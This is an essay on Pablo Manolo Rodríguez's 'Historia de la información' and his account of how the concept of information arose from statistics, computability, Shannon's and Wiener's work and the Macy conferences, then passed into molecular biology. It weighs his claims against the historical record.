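# Pablo Manolo Rodríguez's "Historia de la información" and its account of the origins of cybernetics

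## What is "Historia de la información", and how did Rodríguez come to write it?

*Historia de la información* (Capital Intelectual, Buenos Aires, 2012), by Pablo Esteban Rodríguez, is a short Spanish-language history of the idea of information. Rodríguez, known as Manolo, teaches communication at the University of Buenos Aires and does research for CONICET, Argentina's national research council. The book's full subtitle, as given in his *Curriculum vitae* for the Universidad de Buenos Aires, translates as "from the birth of statistics and modern mathematics to the mass media and virtual communities". Few histories cover all these subjects together. In his work, Rodríguez connects them through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the United States in the 1940s.

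The book is short for the long period it covers, at 144 pages in CONICET's catalogue and 140 in the CV. Neither entry mentions a series or an intended audience, but the length and broad subtitle suggest a survey for students and general readers. Rodríguez had the training to write one, having spent more than five years as a reporter and editor at the Buenos Aires newspaper *Página/12*.

### Three histories and a Greek opening

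In the catalogue abstract, Rodríguez divides the history of information into three parts, one very long, one shorter and one extremely recent. Part of this history concerns information that nobody called by that name, part was driven by changes in transport and communication that began less than two centuries ago, and part is still going on. He also wonders whether people will record the history of the "information revolution" only in writing, or also through voices, images and forms that are invisible today.

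The abstract does not date the three histories, but Rodríguez dates related developments elsewhere. In a 2010 essay he placed the great expansion of statistics in the nineteenth century, and in a later interview he placed the decisive change in mathematics at the start of the twentieth. If the book follows the same dates, its subtitle begins with the shorter history, and the very long one comes before it as a kind of prologue.

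That prologue starts in Athens, where Plato began to write down the dialogues of the agora, the public square, between the fifth and fourth centuries BC. Rodríguez presents this as very strange for the time, since Greek philosophy was then an oral contest. A great work meant an argument well won, and Socrates, Plato's teacher, seemed unbeatable. Rodríguez suggests that Plato may have been answering the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric who were drawing up recipes for persuasive speech, and that the future form of Western philosophy depended on the outcome.

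The episode is a good place to begin a history of information because it involves no machine and no mathematics. An argument moves from one medium to another, which changes what philosophy can be. The story is a little too tidy, though. Rodríguez offers Plato's motive only as a possibility, and the dialogues are literary compositions, not transcripts of conversations in the square. Neither caveat undermines the point about the change of medium.

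### What cybernetics is

A thermostat is the usual simple example of a cybernetic device. It measures the temperature of a room, compares the reading with the temperature someone has chosen, and turns the heating on or off. The room then warms or cools, which changes the next reading. Engineers call this loop feedback. The system's output returns to its input, so the system can correct its own behaviour. Cybernetics became more than a branch of engineering because Wiener and others held that the same description fits an animal keeping its body warm or a person reaching for a cup.

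Rodríguez set out his understanding of the field in a chapter for *Cuestiones sobre epistemología, teoría y metodología del campo de la comunicación*, edited by Giordano, Souza and colleagues (2011). The collection draws on ten years of an Argentine online journal, so the chapter may be older than its date. His account uses a few linked notions, the most basic of which is information. Wiener had written that information is neither matter nor energy. Rodríguez takes this to mean that cybernetics added a new physical category to the universe. He says that until the 1940s the natural sciences had treated the world as made basically of matter and energy. Information in the new sense is the measure of how organised anything is, not "data" as in everyday speech.

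People had always thought of communication as something humans do, but the cyberneticists also changed this idea, making communication a property of animals, humans and machines. Rodríguez writes that if information is the measure of organisation, communication sets it in motion.

The remaining notion, the system, draws on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. In a closed system, which is cut off from its surroundings, entropy (roughly, disorder) tends to grow. An open system, such as a living organism, exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings and can keep or even increase its order. Wiener used this contrast to justify comparing people with machines. A passage that Rodríguez quotes describes both as pockets of decreasing entropy inside a larger whole where entropy tends to increase.

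Rodríguez goes too far when he writes that open systems refute the idea that the universe's energy leads to its dissolution. They don't, because an organism maintains its internal order by creating greater disorder outside, as Wiener's own sentence implies. The error matters less for the history than for the physics, since Rodríguez's account relies on the cyberneticists' belief that organisation deserved a name and a science of its own, and that belief is well documented in Wiener's writing.

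### What an episteme is

Readers also need the French philosopher Michel Foucault's concept of the episteme, the shared order that determines what can count as knowledge in a given period. In an interview with Lorca (2020) for *Página/12*, Rodríguez described it more informally as a fundamental code of the culture, by which all the little soldiers fall into line.

Foucault's main example is the modern episteme, which he described in *Les mots et les choses* (*The Order of Things*). Rodríguez retells the argument in *Episteme posmoderna y sociedades de control* (2010), an article about Foucault and his contemporary Gilles Deleuze. In the nineteenth century, natural history ended and biology made life an object of study. Economics did the same for labour, and philology for language. Human beings live, work and speak, so all three sciences applied to them. They also form ideas about these activities,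 which made them both the knowers and the object of knowledge. Foucault called this double figure "man", and the human sciences, such as psychology and sociology, developed around it. He thought the figure was recent and might well disappear, and he compared it to a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea.

Foucault left only scattered remarks on what might replace it, and Rodríguez treats two of them as clues. In a lecture in Tunis in 1969, Foucault observed that linguistics was converging with the theory of information, and that researchers in fields from molecular biology to sociology were now looking for codes and messages that pass between senders and receivers. In an interview with a Swedish magazine, he said that people in the nineteenth century had wanted to explain everything, whereas people now wanted to say everything by transcribing every problem into a universal notation. After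 Foucault's death in 1984, Deleuze wrote that human forces had entered into relation with the forces of information, and that the result was something other than man.

From these materials Rodríguez proposes a "postmodern episteme", in which information and communication have the organising role that the figure of man once had. He calls the name provisional, which is sensible because Foucault never described such an episteme at length; Deleuze and Rodríguez developed the structure from a few sentences. It is uncertain how much of this framework went into the 2012 book, whose catalogue keywords are information, cybernetics and technology and include no philosopher. The framework does appear in the 2010 article and the much larger 2019 book.

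### From a student's reading to the book

Rodríguez encountered cybernetics long before he thought of connecting it to Foucault. As he told Osorio and Polo in *Interrogar el espíritu técnico del mundo* (2021), he was a communication student in Buenos Aires in 1994 when he read a text on cybernetics and then one by Wiener. Little else on the subject was available. He had no email, and people in the city did not yet keep computers at home. He sensed a very powerful discourse in cybernetics, an intuition he says still drives him, but as an undergraduate he had no idea what to do with it.

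Rodríguez first wrote his undergraduate thesis on it and graduated in 1998. Around 2002 he went to France to study with Lucien Sfez, whose political and epistemic theory of cybernetics was more or less what Rodríguez wanted to work on. He completed a master's degree at the University of Paris I in 2004. He recalls that the academic level and manners there did not much impress him, but in France he discovered the work of Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher of technology who, unlike Foucault, was not well known. Back in Buenos Aires he taught in a seminar on computing and society, completed a second master's degree in 2008 and defended his doctoral thesis in 2009.

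Rodríguez was also interested in French philosophy, above all in Foucault, who he felt "always said the right word". At some point he realized that he could treat cybernetics within an epistemic frame, by doing what Foucault called archaeology, the study of the rules that made a body of knowledge possible. He also drew on Simondon, whose work he came to through Deleuze.

If this recollection is right, the order of events counts in Rodríguez's favour. He started with a puzzle about cybernetics and then found a theory of epistemes that seemed to fit, rather than starting with the theory and looking for a science to illustrate it. He was recalling this 27 years later, and scholars tend to remember their path as more direct than it was, but the dates of the degrees in his CV agree with his account.

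The text closest to the book in time and subject is *La información*, an essay of a few pages that Rodríguez (2010) wrote for *Encrucijadas*, a magazine of the University of Buenos Aires. It reads in places like a sketch for the book. Rodríguez argues that technology has forced people to ask again what society, education, production and life are, and that the notion of information is central to each of these areas. He dismisses the old quarrel between lovers and haters of technology. Both sides, he says, treat technology as a single thing whose effects people can only enjoy or suffer, although each technical system has its own meanings and interests behind it. He thinks it more useful to isolate the scientific notion of information and ask where it came from.

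His answer in the essay covers much of what the book's subtitle promises. Information theory grew up in a scientific world that had lost its old certainties after statistics spread through the nineteenth century and relativity and quantum mechanics arrived early in the twentieth. The new vocabulary then let social, biological and technical knowledge mix as never before. Information also became valuable to economies and states. Rodríguez traces this from the sociologists of "post-industrial" society in the 1960s, through the "information society" projects of the 1970s and the deregulation of the 1990s, to commercial wars over software. He ends by saying that it may be time to examine critically how information came to hold this position, and a history of information was the obvious next step.

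The subject was moving fast, and its vocabulary was changing too. In the essay, Rodríguez remarks that what people used to call "virtual communities" they now call "social networks", and that the change obscures the technology. The subtitle of his book, published two years later, still used "virtual communities", which keeps the technology in view, though the publisher may have chosen the term.

### Between the thesis and the larger book

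Rodríguez's 2009 thesis also led to a second, better-known book, *Las palabras en las cosas* ("Words in Things"), which the Buenos Aires publisher Cactus released in 2019. Its title changes one word of Foucault's *Las palabras y las cosas*, the Spanish title of *The Order of Things*. Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that the thesis is the basis of this book and makes up about half of it. He dates the idea for this book, not the 2012 one, to his reading in 1994.

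*Historia de la información* came out three years after the thesis and seven years before the big book. Rodríguez doesn't mention it when he describes how he got from one to the other, so we can only infer that it drew on the thesis. The inference is fair, because he had just finished a doctorate that grew out of his work on cybernetics, and because he begins the story of information in the later book with statistics, as the 2012 subtitle does. Pirrotta, Lerman and Batyk introduce him as the author of both books in *Se naturalizó que los Estados y las corporaciones recopilen datos*.

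They differ greatly in scale. Ortiz Palacios (2019), reviewing *Las palabras en las cosas*, describes a 512-page book with eleven chapters, an introduction and an epilogue, and an archive that spans statistical mechanics, telegraphy, cybernetics, molecular biology and systems theory. Rodríguez describes the first two chapters as a reckoning with Foucault. The last three are about politics. They cover societies that govern by continuous control, power over life at the molecular level, and the "dividual", Deleuze's word for a person whom data systems split into separate profiles. Heredia (2020), in *Pablo Manolo Rodríguez, Las palabras en las cosas*, reads the book as using Foucault's archaeology to reconstruct the system of thought that emerged after the Second World War.

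The subtitles show how the two books differ. The 2012 subtitle is chronological, running from statistics to virtual communities. The 2019 subtitle is "knowledge, power and subjectivation between algorithms and biomolecules", and its first three terms are the headings under which scholars usually sort Foucault's work.

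## How does Rodríguez explain the birth of the concept of information?

Rodríguez traces the modern concept of information to nineteenth-century statistics and early twentieth-century mathematics. He explained how the two fit together in interviews after the 2012 book came out, mainly in a 2021 interview with Osorio and Polo. He told them that information theory results from the relation between statistics, by then an established body of knowledge, and the theory of computability, which studies what a step-by-step procedure can and cannot work out.

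In the 2010 essay, Rodríguez instead paired statistics with the new physics and didn't mention computability. By 2012, modern mathematics had replaced physics, at least in the book's subtitle.

### Statistics and the order of signs

Rodríguez's account of statistics relies on *The Taming of Chance* (1990), by the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking. Hacking describes how European states in the 1820s and 1830s began to print huge quantities of figures about births, crimes, illnesses and suicides. The figures were strangely regular. People killed themselves for many private reasons, yet the number of suicides in a city hardly changed from year to year, and an official could compare it with another city's without knowing anything about the dead. Hacking argues that people slowly came to treat such regularities as laws in their own right, which could explain events without anyone tracing the individual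 causes.

As he told Lorca (2020), Rodríguez concludes from this that in statistics the signs arrange themselves, and representations acquire a meaning beyond the things they stand for. Foucault had held that the figure of man kept representation captive in the modern episteme. Rodríguez thinks an order of signs partly independent of humans was already forming in the same period, and that cybernetics later brought it into the open.

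Clerks chose the categories, and Hacking knows how much depends on those choices, so "arrange themselves" is too strong. But once the clerks have filled in the table, it contains patterns that none of them put there, and those patterns are enough for Rodríguez's argument.

He also says that statistics became the basis of both thermodynamics and the theory of evolution. This is much truer of physics than of Darwin, whose *Origin of Species* contains very little statistics; Darwin's cousin Francis Galton did far more to bring it into the study of heredity. In physics, James Clerk Maxwell described how the speeds of all the molecules in a gas are distributed instead of following each molecule. Ludwig Boltzmann then related entropy to W, the number of ways the molecules can be arranged without any visible difference to the gas. Physicists now write this relation as S = k log W, where S is entropy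 and k is a constant. Information theory uses the same kind of logarithm.

This long preparation is hard to reconcile with Foucault's method. Ferrari (2020), reviewing *Las palabras en las cosas*, points out that Rodríguez finds the first signs of the new order around 1800, when the modern episteme was only beginning. In his archaeology, Foucault looks for breaks, whereas a build-up lasting more than a century implies continuity. Ferrari adds that Rodríguez notices the difficulty but doesn't explore it in much depth. For a history of information, though, the continuity is an advantage, because a reader can check whether one step led to the next.

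### From Hilbert to computability

The mathematical line starts with David Hilbert, who in 1900 presented a list of open problems to guide mathematics in the new century. Hilbert later proposed to put mathematics on a secure footing by treating it as a formal system, made up of strings of symbols and fixed rules for turning some strings into others. A mathematician could then study the strings without asking what they meant. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem, which was to find a mechanical procedure for determining whether any given formula of basic logic is valid.

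By 1931 Kurt Gödel had damaged Hilbert's larger programme by proving that any consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a procedure can list, can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that the procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist. To show this, Turing had to define exactly what a procedure is, so he imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules.

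A later version of the argument starts from the assumption that some machine could tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that runs this test on itself and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". Either answer would be false, so no such machine can exist. A general decision procedure for logic would make such a machine possible, so that procedure cannot exist either.

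Rodríguez is interested in the resemblance to statistics, where people also learned to work on signs while leaving aside what the signs stood for. He told Osorio and Polo that cybernetics then gave mathematics a material reality, so that it acted on the world as well as representing it.

### Shannon's measure

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" in 1948. In his scheme, a source selects a message, a transmitter encodes it as a signal, and the signal crosses a channel where noise may corrupt it before a receiver decodes it. Mariutti (2020), in *A teoria da informação na primeira fase da cibernética*, quotes the paper's best-known claim among non-engineers, that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Shannon set meaning aside because the designer of a telephone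 line doesn't know what callers will say, so the line has to work for every message they might choose.

The designer does need to know which messages are possible and how probable each one is. Shannon's measure of information uses only these probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

One multiplies the probability p of each possible message by the base-2 logarithm of p, adds up the products and reverses the sign, since the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative. The result is measured in bits.

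A fair coin has two outcomes, each with probability 0.5. The base-2 logarithm of 0.5 is −1, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit per toss. A bent coin might land heads nine times in ten. Less likely outcomes carry more information, so tails carries about 3.32 bits and heads only about 0.15. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss.

The lower figure means a good code can shorten the record of the bent coin. Someone who writes down each toss as a 0 or a 1 uses one digit per toss. They could instead record the tosses in pairs, writing 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. Two heads turn up 81 per cent of the time, so the average falls to 1.29 digits per pair, or about 0.65 per toss. Codes for longer blocks get closer to 0.47, and Shannon proved that no code can average less and still let a reader recover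 every toss.

The bent coin yields 0.47 bits no matter what the toss decides, from who washes the dishes to who goes to prison. Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose essay accompanies Shannon's paper in their joint book, separated this technical problem from the questions of whether the symbols convey the intended meaning and whether they change the receiver's conduct. Mariutti stresses that leaving meaning out of the theory did not imply contempt for it. Weaver thought the technical results also affected the other two questions, because those results concern what people can say over a channel.

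In *El signo de la "sociedad de la información"*, Rodríguez also uses linguistics to explain how meaning dropped out of the concept of information. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure had divided the sign into a signifier, such as a sound, and a signified, the concept that goes with it. Rodríguez argues that later linguists concentrated on the signifier until the problem of how signs refer to things disappeared, and that structuralist linguistics carried Saussure's model into the mathematical theory of information. The chronology doesn't support this. The linguist Roman Jakobson, Rodríguez's main example, adapted Shannon's diagram of communication after Shannon had published it, and engineers had put meaning aside twenty years earlier for their own reasons.

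### Did computability shape Shannon's theory?

Those engineers also worked in the Bell system. Monoskop's annotated bibliography *Information theory* lists two papers by Harry Nyquist on the speed of telegraphy, from 1924 and 1928, among the earlier works that Shannon used in 1948. Nyquist found that the number of independent pulses a channel can carry per second is at most twice its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it lets through. He still called what the telegraph transmitted "intelligence".

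Ralph Hartley changed the word to "information" in a 1928 paper and gave it a formula, H = n log S, where S is the number of available symbols and n is the number of symbols sent. Three letters from a 26-letter alphabet carry about 14 bits. Hartley wanted to compare telegraph wires with radio, and he insisted on physical rather than psychological considerations, so he ignored what a message meant to anyone. Half of what people usually credit to Shannon is already in Hartley's paper. However, Hartley's formula treats Q and E as equally informative, although E is far more common in English. Shannon's formula takes each symbol's probability into account, and it reduces to Hartley's when all the symbols are equally likely and independent.

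Shannon therefore added probability, which is good evidence for the statistical half of Rodríguez's account. Mariutti quotes further evidence from Wiener, who recalled that the idea of a statistical measure of information had occurred to several people at about the same time, and named Shannon, himself and R. A. Fisher. Fisher, a statistician, had already used "information" in the 1920s for a quantity that describes how precisely data can determine an unknown value. His quantity differs from Shannon's, but the word had entered mathematics through statistics before engineers took it up.

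The case for computability is much weaker. Shannon's 1948 paper doesn't cite Turing, Church or Hilbert, and none of its theorems requires a Turing machine. Shannon knew some logic, and his 1937 master's thesis applied George Boole's algebra to relay circuits, but that algebra was developed in the nineteenth century, independently of Hilbert's work. He also met Turing at Bell Laboratories in 1943, when both were doing secret war work, but the meeting alone doesn't show that he derived his theory from Turing's.

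Rodríguez could answer that a list of citations is the wrong test. Foucault's archaeology, as Colautti explains in *Apropiaciones argentinas de la arqueología foucaultiana* (2024), looks for what made statements possible, not for who influenced whom. On that reading, Hilbert and Hartley belong together because both found it natural to handle symbols without their meanings. This is a reasonable claim about the period, but Rodríguez made a different one to Osorio and Polo when he said that information theory "results from" statistics and computability.

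Information theory and computability theory did join later, in the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a way to measure the information in a single string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a program that prints a million random digits must be about as long as the digits themselves. Unlike Shannon's definition, this one requires Turing's theory. Rodríguez's formula therefore describes the information theory of 1965 better than that of 1948. To describe Shannon's work, it should refer to telegraphy instead of computability.

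### Wiener and the anti-aircraft gun

Wiener came to the concept of information through his work during the Second World War on a device to help anti-aircraft guns hit planes. A shell takes many seconds to reach its target, so the gunner has to aim at where the plane will be. Wiener treated the plane's recorded path as a time series, a sequence of measurements containing a true signal and random error, and looked for the calculation that would minimize the average squared error of the prediction. The method assumes that the flight's statistical properties stay the same while the gun is tracking the plane.

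Wiener wrote this up in a secret 1942 report, printed in 300 copies and nicknamed the "Yellow Peril". The predictor never went into service, but its mathematics had a lasting influence. According to Monoskop, Shannon credited the report with the "first clear-cut formulation of communication theory as a statistical problem". Rodríguez's claim about statistics fits Wiener even better than it fits Shannon.

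The idea of feedback came from thinking about the pilot. In Mariutti's account, a pilot makes constant small corrections, guided more by the felt movement of the body than by sight. Wiener concluded that a plane and its pilot together behave like a servomechanism, a machine that corrects its own errors, and that a gun and its operator do too. In 1947 he took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek word for a steersman, who keeps adjusting the rudder for wind and tide.

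If corrections are too strong or arrive too late, the system overshoots, corrects back too far and begins to swing. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether anything similar happens in people. Rosenblueth knew of patients with damage to the cerebellum whose hands swing more and more widely as they reach for a glass. The three men could now describe the failures of a gun and an arm in the same terms, which gave them more reason to think they had found a common science than any general analogy between humans and machines did.

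### Opposite signs

Shannon and Wiener used nearly the same mathematics but interpreted it in opposite ways. Shannon called his measure of information, H, "entropy" because it has the form of the entropy of statistical physics. The more uncertain a source is, the higher its entropy and the more information it produces. Wiener treated information as a measure of organisation, and therefore as the negative of entropy.

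A fair coin toss illustrates the difference between Shannon and Wiener. The observer lacks one bit of knowledge before the toss and gains it from the result. Shannon measured the uncertainty that the toss resolves, while Wiener measured the order gained by resolving it. In a letter to Wiener in October 1948, Shannon called their disagreement partly a "mathematical pun" and said they would get the same numbers for any particular problem.

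Some readers distrusted the link with physics. According to Monoskop, the editor of a 1953 Russian translation of Shannon's paper removed the word "information", put "entropy" in quotation marks and assured the public that the similarity to physical entropy was superficial.

The difference matters for Rodríguez because he follows Wiener when he defines information and Shannon when he explains where it came from. A page of random letters has the highest possible H, but no one would call it highly organised. Anyone who defines information as the measure of organisation and also credits Shannon's theory with giving it scientific form has to specify which sign they are using. Rodríguez tends not to, so a beginner could easily conclude that a bit is a unit of order.

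### The Macy conferences

Rodríguez dates the open appearance of the new episteme to the 1940s and 1950s. He emphasizes the Macy conferences, ten meetings that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored in the United States between 1946 and 1953. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them. Participants included the mathematicians Wiener, John von Neumann and Walter Pitts, and the engineer Bigelow. Rosenblueth and the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson represented the life sciences, and the social scientists included the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead and the psychologist Kurt Lewin.

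Rodríguez told Lorca that cybernetics, and with it the problem of information, arose at these meetings. That puts the origin a little late. Wiener's statistical theory dates from 1942, and Shannon developed his at Bell Laboratories. The conferences brought these ideas to people from other fields, who did not always accept them as they were.

At the eighth conference, in March 1951, the psychologist Alex Bavelas described experiments in which small groups had to solve a problem by passing written notes, and each person could write only to certain others. Bavelas wanted to discuss the information in the notes. Shannon, a guest, replied that he saw no very close connection with information as communication engineers used the term, because the group's difficulty was deciding what to send and to whom, which was a question of meaning. At the same meeting, the British physicist Donald MacKay proposed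 a broader theory that would include how a message changes its recipient. His theory was closer to what the social scientists needed but much harder to measure with, since the same message changes different people in different ways.

Rodríguez also told Lorca that almost no history of science had given the conferences the importance they deserve. By 2020 this claim was hard to defend for specialist work. Steve Heims published a book on the meetings, *The Cybernetics Group*, in 1991. Jean-Pierre Dupuy traced the origins of cognitive science to them in 1994, and N. Katherine Hayles analysed the exchange between Shannon's and MacKay's ideas in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). Ronald Kline returned to the subject in *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015). The surviving record was also in print. Monoskop lists the transactions of the last five conferences and Claus Pias's editions of them, published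 from 2003 onwards.

Rodríguez's complaint is stronger if he meant general histories of science, where cybernetics often gets a page or two between the atomic bomb and DNA, and he was, after all, speaking to a newspaper. It also fits the philosophers he reads. In *Da episteme moderna à axiomática das ciências humanas*, he recounts that in 1953 Simondon proposed a study group on cybernetics to Foucault and the philosopher Louis Althusser at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, without success. In 1966 Foucault published *The Order of Things*, in which linguistics has the place that Rodríguez would give to information.

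### Beside other histories of information

Other writers have also included statistics or mathematical logic in this story. The Belgian sociologist Armand Mattelart opened his history of the information society (2001) with what he called the cult of number, then discussed the governments and companies that promoted the idea of such a society. He is more interested in who gained from this idea than in how Shannon's theory works.

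According to its publisher's description, *The Information* (2011), by the American science writer James Gleick, covers ideas from Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment about entropy, to Gödel's theorem, partly through the lives of Charles Babbage, Turing and Shannon. Gleick therefore included both of Rodríguez's sources for the concept of information in one book, a year before Rodríguez's much shorter one. The main difference is that Rodríguez makes cybernetics central.

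## How did information pass into biology and the social sciences?

Biologists began to describe heredity as information in the 1940s and 1950s. Rodríguez told Osorio and Polo that the handful of people who led cybernetics had not planned for this, and at most had connected information with neurology. Then, he said, molecular biologists came in from outside and announced that they talked about information too.

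Geneticists already relied on statistics. Gregor Mendel had counted peas in the 1860s, and his successors crossed plants and flies and counted the offspring. The counts showed how often a trait reappears, but not what parents pass on. Molecular biologists tried to find out what that was, and Rodríguez argues that the idea of communication gave them a way to talk about it. Anyone who defines communication as the transmission of information can say that molecules communicate.

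### From code-script to programme

Rodríguez says the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote that one molecule gives another orders, as a general does to soldiers, an idea Rodríguez finds bizarre. This is not quite the comparison Schrödinger made in *What Is Life?* (1944), which doesn't have one molecule commanding another. He recalled newspaper reports that General Montgomery had told every soldier in his African campaign the whole plan, and he compared those soldiers to the cells of a body, each of which has a full copy of the chromosomes.

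Other passages support Rodríguez's account better. Schrödinger called the chromosomes a "code-script" for the individual's entire development, and described them as both "law-code and executive power". In the last chapter, *Is Life Based on the Laws of Physics?*, he wrote of "governing atoms" and pictured them as stations of local government, spread through the body and communicating in a common code. He admitted that this description might suit a poet better than a scientist. So Rodríguez is right about the political language, though he is wrong about the general. But Schrödinger's book came out four years before Shannon's paper and Wiener's *Cybernetics*, so this language can't have come from either.

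Schrödinger described chromosomes as both "law-code and executive power". The biologist Sydney Brenner later called this his fundamental error, because chromosomes describe the machinery that builds an organism but are not that machinery. John von Neumann separated the description from the machinery in the late 1940s, when he worked out what a machine would need to reproduce. As De Boeck, Barrios and Shai Comedi (2021) explain in *Los organismos como procesadores de información*, one unit builds things from raw material by following a description, another copies the description, and a controller runs both and puts the copy into the new machine. The description is a separate part, which the machine uses once as instructions and once as something to copy. Cells use DNA in both ways.

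Von Neumann's model had no effect on the experiments of the 1950s, but De Boeck and colleagues, following the historian Lily Kay, think it plausible that he helped spread the vocabulary. He met leading geneticists at conferences throughout the 1940s. If De Boeck and colleagues are right, at least one of Rodríguez's handful of cyberneticists did try to make the connection with heredity.

On 30 May 1953, five weeks after their paper on the double helix, James Watson and Francis Crick wrote that the sequence of bases in DNA was probably "the code which carries the genetical information". Cobb (2013), in *‘Genetical information’*, points out that nobody had written this before. DNA has four bases, while most proteins consist of twenty kinds of amino acid. According to the US National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957*, working out how the bases corresponded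 to the amino acids now became an urgent task. Schrödinger had already used the word "code", but he thought a gene was probably a protein, so he could not have identified the bases as the code's letters.

Biologists named the steps of the process after office work. In transcription, the cell copies the sequence of a gene into a related molecule, RNA. In translation, a structure called the ribosome moves along the RNA three bases at a time and adds the amino acid that matches each triplet, or codon. In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod in Paris and Ernst Mayr at Harvard applied the word "programme" to heredity. In his 2010 essay, Rodríguez remarks that the computing model ended up making DNA a processor, a memory and the programme of life all at once. But a computer needs separate parts for processing and storage, and so does a cell, where proteins and RNA do most of the processing. Describing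 DNA as both processor and memory repeats the mistake that Brenner found in Schrödinger.

### Six bits, whatever the codon does

Shannon's formula is easy to apply to DNA. If the four bases are equally likely and independent, each position carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits and a codon carries 6.

That figure of 6 bits is the same for every codon, so it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. GAG adds glutamic acid to a protein, GTG adds valine, and TAG ends the chain. A change from GAG to GTG at one point in a haemoglobin gene causes sickle-cell disease if a person inherits it from both parents. A change from GAG to GAA at the same point leaves the protein unchanged, because both codons stand for glutamic acid.

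The theory can be used to analyze translation as a channel. The 64 codons have only 21 outcomes, the twenty amino acids and "stop", which means that many codons are synonyms. If all 64 are equally likely, each codon carries 6 bits and the outcome carries about 4.2, so translation loses about 1.8. But this result depends only on the sizes of the groups of synonyms. If valine and glycine, which have four codons each, swapped codons, the outcome would still carry 4.2 bits, even though many proteins would stop working.

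Crick used the word "information" in a different sense. Harvard University's *Crick Protein Synthesis* quotes his 1958 definition, "the precise determination of sequence", whether of bases or of amino acids. This definition does not involve probabilities. In this sense, GAG and GTG carry different information because they specify different amino acids. Crick based his "central dogma" on this definition. The dogma holds that once information has passed into a protein, it cannot get out again.

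In 1970, Howard Temin and others showed that a tumour virus can make DNA from an RNA template. This seemed to contradict the dogma, and *Nature* ran the headline "Central dogma reversed". Crick (1970) replied in *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology* that he had ruled out only transfers from protein to protein or from protein back to nucleic acid, neither of which the virus carried out.

Rodríguez says that biologists adopted these models without much "epistemological vigilance", an expression he takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. This criticism is unfair to Crick, who defined "information" in a sentence and could say which experiment would count against him, but it applies much better to the people who later used the word without his definition.

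### Was it only a metaphor?

In "The Bandwagon", a one-page editorial of 1956, Shannon was among the first to complain that information theory had become a fashion and that people were carrying it into biology, psychology, linguistics and economics on the strength of its name. He expected some of these applications to succeed, but only through slow work with hypotheses and experiments, since moving words into a new field proves nothing. In *Información, computación y cognición*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (2010) makes the related point that information as people ordinarily understand it belongs to semantics and not to statistics, so Shannon would not have been surprised at how much adapting his concepts need in other fields.

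Kay's history of the genetic code, *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (2000), turns this into an objection to molecular biology. De Boeck and colleagues draw on it to argue that terms such as message, alphabet and programme lost their technical content when they entered biology and survived as powerful metaphors, at first without a clear experimental agenda. They attribute much of the metaphors' appeal to Cold War patronage, and say that funding moved in the 1950s from the Rockefeller Foundation to mostly military bodies. But the bodies they list include the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which are civilian. This weakens their argument about patronage, though it doesn't affect their argument that the terms became metaphors.

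The history of the code gives some support to both sides. In 1957 Crick and two colleagues asked how a cell could read each triplet from the right starting point. They proposed that only some triplets have a meaning, chosen so that reading out of step always produces nonsense. This rules out AAA, because two in a row could be read from the wrong starting point, and it rules out CCC, GGG and UUU for the same reason. The remaining 60 triplets fall into groups of three that are rotations of one another, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, and only one from each group can be allowed. That leaves exactly twenty. The proposal was beautiful coding theory, but it was false. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei showed that UUU does have a meaning when they put RNA made only of the base U into a cell extract and got a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine.

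Shannon was right that the answer had to come from the laboratory, but the question Nirenberg and Matthaei were answering was about a code. By 1966 biologists had identified all 64 of its entries. Since anyone can check those entries, "code" seems to be more than a figure of speech here. Stegmann (2016), who studied how Crick, Watson, the physicist George Gamow and their co-workers used the word between 1953 and 1958, considers the possibility that what they were describing resembled human symbol systems, which would have given them a reason to choose it.

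The concept of feedback passed into biology with even less distortion. In 1956 the American biochemist Edwin Umbarger found that when bacteria have plenty of the amino acid isoleucine, the isoleucine blocks the first enzyme in the chain of reactions that produces it. Production falls until the supply runs down. Umbarger called this negative feedback, and the term applied literally, because the process regulates itself as a thermostat does. Rodríguez concentrates on information and communication, but feedback would have given him a stronger case for the influence of cybernetics on biology.

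Rodríguez answered the charge of metaphor by telling Osorio and Polo that he does not say biomolecules communicate, only that the scientists who work on them say so. This is a good defence for a historian, whose job is to explain why people came to talk in a certain way. It defends his other remarks less well, because he also calls the passage into biology uncontrolled and plainly thinks the verbs absurd, which requires a view on whether they fit. He adds that the models caught on because biologists acquired techniques to back them up, starting with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but the dictionary was complete several years earlier.

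### DNA and patents

Rodríguez thinks the choice of words had economic consequences. In the 2010 essay he argues that as long as biologists saw DNA as programme, processor and memory all at once, owning and altering it looked like a cure for everything. Companies could make parts of life scarce by patenting gene segments, and funding agencies put their money into DNA research, which reinforced the idea that the double helix was all that mattered. He also blames this view for the belief that criminality lies in the genes.

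Rodríguez gave Osorio and Polo a fuller version. If DNA controls an organism's development, it makes sense to sequence it and claim the pieces. But if the cell and its surroundings also regulate DNA, as many geneticists now hold, an owner would have to claim something like a whole ecosystem. He says companies noticed this long ago and moved on to patenting processes, such as the activity of an enzyme.

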